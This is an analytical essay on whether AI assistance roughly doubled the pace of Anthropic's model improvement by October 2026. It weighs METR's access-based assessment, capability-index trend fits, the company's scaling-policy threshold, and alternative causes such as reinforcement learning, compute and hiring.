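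The answer depended heavily on where the break between the two lines was placed. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. But the later line then covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so one high score determines its slope. That score was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also warned that a different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make the model's lead look larger or smaller.

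Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the new model didn't match Mythos Preview, which only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use. In the document published with Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month.

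A larger model is the most natural explanation for the difference. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so Todd inferred that it might be about five times as large. A company can increase model size that much only occasionally, so the increase would produce a jump and then a return to the old slope. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, drew the same conclusion from Opus 4.7, which he placed "almost exactly on the line". Anthropic's ordinary-sized models were improving at the usual rate, and Mythos Preview's extra points seemed to come from its size.

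Todd also thought the jump might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The company had been behind on the public ECI. When outsiders converted its internal scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview scored about 161, roughly on the industry-wide trend, so it could have been a big step for Anthropic without being unusual for the field. The conversion used Anthropic's own data, so it was not an independent measurement. Todd also suggested that models were acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would help them with longer and longer tasks and make the acceleration continue.

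He took AI assistance seriously as an explanation but thought it unlikely. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, so AI assistance would have had to triple the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's weights, researchers would have needed to be more than ten times as productive as without AI. Anthropic's staff had reported being a median of two times as productive with Opus 4.6, the best model they had during most of the relevant work.

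Anthropic's own explanation was that specific advances by human researchers produced the gains it could identify. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. The explanation fits Opus 4.7's ordinary score only if the advances mainly helped the larger model or came too late for the smaller one.

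Some readers took Opus 4.7's position close to the trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview wasn't speeding up Anthropic's research. But nine days is far too short for research done with one model to end up in the next. Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence for the wider claim that AI in general wasn't speeding up the research. The old trend would have added 2.6 points in the ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was one point above the line. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, progress 1.4 times as fast would explain that extra point, but so would luck with no speedup at all.

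Distinguishing a single jump from a lasting acceleration would require later models. Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, didn't help, because Anthropic judged that it didn't go beyond Mythos Preview either. Six months after Mythos Preview, a single jump would leave the best model still 5.8 points above the old line, while a lasting doubling of the pace would put it 12.6 points above. The difference of nearly seven points would be large enough to see despite the scatter.

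### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected AI help to have a modest effect in 2026. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the probability that the pace of AI progress would triple at some point before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

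The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. This raised the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration to 18% but left the experts' almost unchanged, at 20.5%, so most participants still thought it unlikely. The groups were tiny, and on some questions individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A doubling in 2026 wouldn't prove the participants wrong, because their forecasts were about a tripling and ran until 2029.

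Other forecasts were about the near future. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. On a trend of 15 points a year, that would add 2.3 to 4.5 points, so a year of data might not have shown the speedup even if Greenblatt was right. An earlier Redwood Research essay, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, predicted that AI systems would perhaps double the speed of research engineering by early 2027. It also predicted that Anthropic's much bolder forecast would be clearly falsified by mid-2027. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that AI help would start to bend the trend in about 2028.

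If METR's later findings are right, the AI Futures Project was also too cautious, even though it had spent years describing how AI could take over AI research. In August, even with its most aggressive settings, it put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 below 4%. In November, it inferred a speedup of 1.7 from METR's findings.

These forecasts could be badly wrong for November even though the forecasters read the charts correctly in the spring. Lifland and colleagues used a speedup of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. AI's contribution on top of unaided progress would then have risen from 20% to 70% in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If it had been growing at that rate all along, it would have been only about 6% in November 2025. On a trend of 15 points a year, AI would have added a total of 1.2 points by May 2026, half the usual scatter, and 4.2 points by November. A forecaster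 looking at the chart in May would have seen nothing unusual and learned almost nothing about the rest of the year.

Measures of how researchers work can change sooner than capability trends, since they don't have to wait for new models. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes people who didn't believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace until METR investigated, and who seemed so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. He has a case, since staff estimates, code output and agent use had all been climbing for months. But there had been good reasons to discount such figures. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and the most impressive early claims about Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic looked into them. A sensible forecaster would have paid more attention to the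 growth of these figures than to their level, and would still have been very unsure.

### What is left of the argument

The faster trend METR measured began around October 2025, so it doesn't contradict the conclusion that AI help had little effect before then. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. Anyone who said in mid-2025 that AI wasn't yet accelerating progress much was probably right.

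The expectation that progress would not keep accelerating also still partly holds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a roughly twofold speedup from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would hold research back, but not the claim that shortages would begin to matter at higher speeds, which he had always found more plausible. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

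The argument from missing acceleration was also weak because most people could see only the models that companies had released, a problem that better statistics could not have fixed. Mowshowitz notes that, based on those models alone, one could still claim in November 2026 that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account. The forecaster Peter Wildeford likewise pointed out that the acceleration becomes visible only when the internal models are included.

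Outsiders can therefore be months late in detecting an acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. Toner and colleagues had suggested that companies disclose the gap between their internal and public models, partly because a company that gains an advantage from automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer.

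A growing delay between finishing and releasing models can hide even a large acceleration. Suppose a company normally releases its models three months after finishing them, and its progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year six months ago. Its best internal model is now 7.5 points above the old trend. Its latest public model is 3.8 points above the old public trend if the delay is still three months, but 1.3 points below it if the delay has grown to five months. In the second case, progress appears to have slowed.

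## How fast were Anthropic's models improving by October 2026?

By October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Most of the METR staff who spent eleven weeks examining the company's records reached this judgment, which METR published on 5 November. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and outsiders can't check much of the case for it because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

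### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

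The records METR saw covered both main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes the computing power Anthropic used for each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys.

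METR had much more access for its November assessment than outside evaluators usually get. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. For the November assessment, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), though Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR never asked to try the unreleased models, so what it knows about them comes from Anthropic's measurements and staff.

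Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

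METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". There is some reason to trust that judgment, since METR had already published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. But METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

### From test scores to a slope

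The main public evidence is the AECI, which works like the public index but adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

Every score on such an index is uncertain, which is partly why Epoch AI recently changed how it calculates the public one. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified error margins and allows direct comparisons between models.

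To measure the pace of progress, METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and removes the effect of changes in release delays.

A trend with one bend and no jump has the form

score = a + b·t before the bend, and

score = a + b·t₀ + r·b·(t − t₀) after it.

Here t is time, t₀ is the date of the bend and b is the old slope in points per year. The ratio r is the new slope divided by the old one, so r = 1 means the slope didn't change. METR put the bend at October 2025. The old slope was about 15 points a year and the new one about 29, which gives a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the new pace, Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously had in nearly two.

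If five points on the AECI correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did on the public index, the doubling time for Anthropic's best models fell from about four months to about two. METR's public chart showed a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, but it covers released models from all companies.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores. It does not include uncertainty from the choice of models or from the method used to convert test results into points.

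To compare gains at different points on a benchmark, the method has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose Anthropic's best model goes from 50% to 60% on a benchmark in one half-year, and a later model goes from 90% to 95% in another. Under the S-shaped formula behind the public index, the second gain is 1.8 times as large as the first. If difficulty instead follows the ordinary bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard tasks, the second gain is only 1.4 times as large. An analyst using the first assumption would therefore report much more acceleration than one using the second, even with the same test results.

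This example is invented, but METR found that the same kind of choice matters for the AECI. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate of the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index supports some speedup under every assumption METR tried, but it can't establish a doubling on its own.

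METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speedup is a correction of old errors and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to ability and the lower ratio deserves less weight.

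The history of the industry may also contribute. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, separates the public ECI scores by company. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so now that both have, it is the faster of the two and has caught up.

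If that is right, the period METR used for comparison already included OpenAI's faster progress, so the change should be smaller for all developers together than for Anthropic alone. nostalgebraist also suspects that both breaks had the same cause, the large-scale training of reasoning models, which would leave less for AI assistance to explain.

METR's overall judgment that progress is about twice as fast draws on the interviews and the redacted evidence as well as the 1.9 estimate. It also describes the pace in October 2026, whereas the 1.9 averages over the preceding year. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, a range that reflects judgment and isn't a second confidence interval.

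Press reports often left out a further qualification, that METR's judgment covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own November tests found models still weak at some open-ended research work. If progress on such work has been slower, the general improvement in Anthropic's models is less than a doubling.

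### A jump, a steeper slope or both

The unreleased models provide a test of whether Claude Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. Zinner (2026) notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested that it was.

The table compares three possible histories. It uses METR's old slope of about 15.3 points a year and sets the jump at 5.8 points, the amount by which Mythos Preview beat the old trend.

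| Points above the old line | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025, no jump | 6.9 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Jump in April, then the old slope | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump in April, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10.6 |

In April the three histories were about one point apart, too close to distinguish given the usual scatter of 2.5 points. By October, METR's fitted line was almost eight points higher than it would have been after a single jump followed by ordinary progress. That gap is about three times the usual scatter, which makes the single-jump history hard to defend.

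The third history is harder to reject because it ends only about three points below METR's line. Its slope comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. The contributor found it hard not to assume a jump, since Mythos Preview was so much better than the later Opus 4.7. Allowing for a jump, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Another chart started the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because a new model's help takes time to show up in its successors, and this raised the ratio to 1.69.

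METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, which seems to count against a jump caused by model size. But dprkay points out that METR could be right about the slope and model size could still have caused a jump. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have used about as much computation as the long-run trend would predict, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

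The slope also differs between families of models. The recent trend rises 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. These trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the smaller models have been catching up by learning from the output of Mythos models, a method called distillation. If so, some of their rapid progress would be temporary.

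Some of the unreleased models may also add little independent evidence. Two of them, labeled "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" on METR's chart, have the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points away, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay infers that each is a different version of the public model it matches. If so, they are closer to repeat measurements than to new data points, and even fewer models support the case against a lone jump.

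After trying these versions, dprkay guessed that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The trend would then have been getting steeper, and METR's single straight line since October 2025 would average over the change. dprkay also says the pattern may be noise. These are informal redrawings of one published chart, so they can't show which history is right. But they show that the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.65 when the analyst allows for a jump, and allowing for one is reasonable.

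### Anthropic's own estimates in 2026

Anthropic had already published similar estimates, which changed as the company added models. The April ratio of 1.86 was based on very few models, but METR found almost exactly the same slopes seven months later, with several more models included. The later models must therefore have been close, on average, to an extension of the April trend line.

The estimates in between were lower. Mowshowitz reports that the Opus 5.5 system card, from late September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for the smaller Haiku model about 1.7. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. Adding or removing a few models can evidently change the ratio by several tenths, which is another reason to treat 1.9 and 2 as the same result.

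In its August public risk report, Anthropic judged that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. It was less confident of this than before because, as Benzinga reports, its most concrete tests were becoming unable to detect improvements in its models.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report, which METR could read, was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

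Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR's assessment in November would then have surprised that reader, but not Anthropic's staff. The wording mattered because a factor of two was also a threshold in the company's safety policy.

### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules that ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

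- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
- The doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The July wording is easier to meet than the test Anthropic described in April, a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace. Suppose progress is now twice as fast and AI caused about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which falls short of the April test. Under the July wording, the whole doubling can count if AI is a plausible explanation for it. An expected doubling is also enough, even before it shows up in finished models.

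However, the policy's baseline is stricter than METR's. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose Anthropic's models improved by 17 points a year for the first 13 months of that period and by 11.5 points a year for the last six. The average is about 15.3 points a year, so a new pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average. But if 13 months is long enough to be "sustained", the policy would use the faster early pace, and the new pace would be only 1.7 times that.

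In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This shows that Anthropic considered the possibility close enough to tell investors about. It doesn't show that Anthropic had already met the threshold, because companies have legal reasons to mention possible risks in an S-1.

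METR went a little further, calling it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. This is a cautious claim, but it concerns models three months older than the ones in the main assessment.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she took no part in the investigation, didn't see the redacted evidence and was speaking for herself. Her strongest argument is based on the policy's wording, which counts expected speedups. Anthropic's measured speedup was 1.9, and its newest models had pushed that figure up, so the company should probably have expected to reach 2 soon if it hadn't already.

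The case against her reading is that the policy's threshold concerns overall capabilities, while the AECI and METR's judgment mostly cover tasks that are easy to specify and grade. METR's central estimate is also slightly below two. Its confidence interval, taken at face value, implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds two, and a faster baseline would lower that chance further.

In early November, Anthropic could reasonably have said that it hadn't observed a doubling, but it would have had less reason to say that it didn't expect one.

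## How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

AI assistance probably caused between two-fifths and four-fifths of the rise in Anthropic's pace by October 2026, though nobody has measured the share. METR guesses four-fifths, and a critic who attributes more of the rise to chips estimates close to two-fifths.

Anthropic's scores began to climb about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but over the same year the company also hired researchers, added computing power and changed how it trained its models, so the trend alone isn't enough to determine how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Measuring AI's share would require comparing Anthropic with a hypothetical company that has the same staff and chips but no AI tools. If that company's models improved at 1.3 times the old pace, AI would account for 0.6 of the 0.9 increase in pace, or two-thirds.

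### METR's guess

METR judged that AI caused most, "perhaps ≈80%", of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

The 80% is a guess. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't examine them.

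Parts of the interviews are public. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The published version replaces a third researcher's favoured explanation with "[redacted non-AI factor]", as dprkay points out.

In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Under Greenblatt's weights, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast, well above what METR measured. Cotra finds the 12-fold figure more believable because it is close to her estimate of the uplift needed to sustain a doubled pace.

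### What different shares would mean

The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. If AI caused 80% of the measured rise of 0.9, it contributed 0.72, which alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column uses Greenblatt's weights and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

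| AI's share of the rise | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace without AI | Speedup over progress without AI | Researcher uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The 1.7 figure compares progress with the old pace. Anthropic's hypothetical twin without AI would also have sped up, to 1.18 times the old pace if METR is right, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as the twin's.

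The last column gives a rough check on the share. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, corresponds to a share a little above 60%. Redwood Research's lower guess of 1.55 corresponds to about a third, but that guess dates from April, when the models were weaker.

AI's contribution depends as much on the size of the acceleration as on the share due to AI. METR's plausible range for the new pace of progress is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, its speedup would be 1.24 times at the low end and 2.6 times at the high end.

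AI's share of the acceleration also depends on how it is calculated, because causes can multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.27 times as fast, for a total of 1.9. Taking AI away would remove 70% of the increase, but adding AI without the other changes would have produced only 56% of it. The comparison with a twin gives the 70% figure.

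### A coincidence in the dates

The gains that Anthropic's researchers reported in September 2025 would have made overall progress only about 9% faster. That is too little to explain a near-doubling that began in October, which supports METR's view that other factors mattered at first.

If the pace was a steady 1.9 throughout the year, the contribution from other factors must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew, from about 0.8 of the 0.9 rise at the start to only 0.18 at the end. That could happen if, for example, the gains from expanding reinforcement learning were running out, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two changes to cancel.

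A simpler possibility is that the pace rose during the year, as dprkay suspects. Another is that the other factors never faded much and AI's share in October was well below 80%. The AECI includes too few models to show which of these happened.

### Larger training runs

The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic trained bigger models. METR's finding on training computation counts against this, as does some evidence that Anthropic's chief science officer made public in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training computation had typically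 been too high.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov observes that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 operations. These models matter most for the slope, so a larger model could still explain part of the jump in April.

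Kaplan's article weakens the case that more training computation explains the acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI produced the better algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of more training computation from the total improvement. The remainder can include a researcher's idea, a better dataset, an experiment that needed extra chips, or a method that Claude proposed and tested. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes on more algorithm research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. His forecast is little evidence of who found last year's improvements.

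Gains from algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from computation, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that measured only the large run would record a fourfold algorithmic gain, although most of it depended on scale. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithms every few months, and scale changes little in that time, so the distortion is probably small for them.

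### More chips for experiments

METR's finding about training computation doesn't cover the chips used to run experiments. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once you count the extra chips a company gives its more productive researchers.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by giving them K times as much computing power for experiments. Research then speeds up by

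K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and chips for 45%. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, chips for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

Labour could instead have supplied 80% of the combined gain only if the company added far fewer chips than is optimal under the formula. If K is four, computing power for experiments would have grown only about 1.5-fold in response, not fourfold. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli finds such a small response implausible after a full year.

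A smaller response is easier to believe if extra chips are expensive. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training runs and paying customers, and the even split assumes that each additional chip costs no more than the last. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic was evidently able to get more chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole. But one researcher METR interviewed said the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Tadepalli takes this as a sign of how much chips matter. The remark also suggests that the supply of chips hadn't kept up with researchers' productivity, which would put AI's share above 44%.

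METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. The imaginary twin has no AI tools, but it could have either the chips Anthropic owns today or the smaller number Anthropic would have bought if AI had never made its researchers more productive. Giving the twin today's chips treats the extra ones as a separate cause of the acceleration, while giving it the smaller number attributes their effect to AI, which gave Anthropic a reason to buy them. The first comparison is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to limit computing power for experiments, which is the kind of rule Tadepalli's analysis favours.

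### Reinforcement learning and data

Kaplan's article also contains evidence about reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). If two models have the same loss but different capability scores, something other than better pretraining must explain the difference. The table gives some of the figures collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

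| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. By October 2026, Anthropic's best models were about 14 points above the company's old trend, so reinforcement learning could in principle explain the whole excess. This makes it the strongest alternative explanation to AI assistance, and nostalgebraist suspects it is the real cause.

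However, Anthropic was already benefiting from reinforcement learning before its trend steepened. It gained ten points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in eight months, or 15 points a year, which matches the old trend. For reinforcement learning to have steepened the trend, Anthropic would have had to start expanding or improving it much faster than before. It could have done that without faster growth in total training computation, by shifting computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so METR's finding doesn't obviously rule out this cause.

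The newest models are harder to explain in this way. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower pretraining loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, so Anthropic must have improved pretraining too. The gains from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. dprkay thinks it already uses so much of the training computation that its share may be impossible to double again.

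Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that improvements in data quality might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. But some of those improvements could come from AI assistance, because models can write practice problems, filter text and generate examples for other models to learn from. If Claude made the data better, the resulting progress is due to AI assistance as well as better data.

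### Hiring, discoveries and benchmarks

METR's report quotes 11 researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them brought up hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. But Anthropic was already growing under the old trend, so only unusually fast hiring would make the trend steeper. By Greenblatt's weights, a rise of 0.18, which is all of the non-AI part in METR's guess, would require about 50% more researchers than Anthropic would have had if its earlier growth had continued. The full 0.9 would require at least 4.7 times as many. Hiring could therefore have contributed noticeably, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

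A single discovery would normally cause one jump in progress, and the unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only one jump. A discovery could have a longer effect if it opened a new line of research, as reasoning models did. Anthropic credited human advances for Mythos Preview's gains, which also fits the view that AI mattered less in the first months of the acceleration.

Training aimed at benchmarks can make models better at the tests without making them equally better at the work the tests represent. EconoTimes reports METR's warning that this overfitting could have pushed its estimate up. If so, part of the rise would not be real, and there would be less acceleration to attribute to AI. If the true pace were 1.4 times the old one, the figure METR found when it included all developers, an 80% share would imply an AI speedup of only 1.3.

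### Did other companies speed up too?

If AI tools caused Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar tools should be speeding up as well. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but in nostalgebraist's comparison, the company's public trend has stayed roughly straight since 2024. This is evidence against AI tools having a large effect, since OpenAI's agents improved greatly during those two years.

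OpenAI's straight line on the public index is only weak evidence against a speedup from AI. OpenAI's agents logged fewer hours than its people until June 2026, and the research they helped with may only now be reaching finished models. The index also leaves out unreleased models. And AI help could have kept the line straight by offsetting a slowdown.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would be more informative if only one of them used good AI tools. Suppose AI raises the pace by 50% at both, and Anthropic also benefits from a new training method. Subtracting OpenAI's acceleration from Anthropic's would remove the effect of AI and leave only the effect of the training method. The best comparison would be with a company that has similar staff and chips but much weaker agents, and no company clearly fits that description.

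OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss curve in November, including an unreleased model, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. If pretraining began improving faster at both companies as their agents got better, reinforcement learning at Anthropic would be a less convincing explanation for the acceleration. But faster growth in chips at both companies could produce the same pattern.

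### What would settle the share

The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly assign its research teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, give every team the same chips for three months, and measure how much each team reduced the computation needed to reach a given capability. Because every team would have the same chips, the difference between the two groups would isolate the effect of the better model. Teams couldn't share their discoveries until the end, and the company would have to accept slower work from half of them.

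The METR pilot that compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used this design on a small scale. Using Greenblatt's weights, if all of a researcher's work sped up by the pilot's factor of 1.8, overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The real difference is probably smaller, because the pilot's task suited agents well.

Better records would help separate the other causes. Monthly figures since 2024 for staff numbers and for computing power used in training, reinforcement learning and experiments would show which inputs began growing faster in late 2025. Anthropic has begun publishing such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computing power during one week in July. But data from a single week can't show a change.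 Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a plan for METR to check how the company divided computing power between capabilities and safety. According to oaoage, Anthropic now wants to track how much AI speeds up its research and to share data with OpenAI and others.

A company could also use the same data to retrain small models at several scales with its algorithms from 2024, 2025 and 2026. That would show how much faster the algorithms had improved and how much of the gain depended on scale. To find out how many of the improvements its researchers would have made without AI, the company would still have to take AI tools away from some of them.

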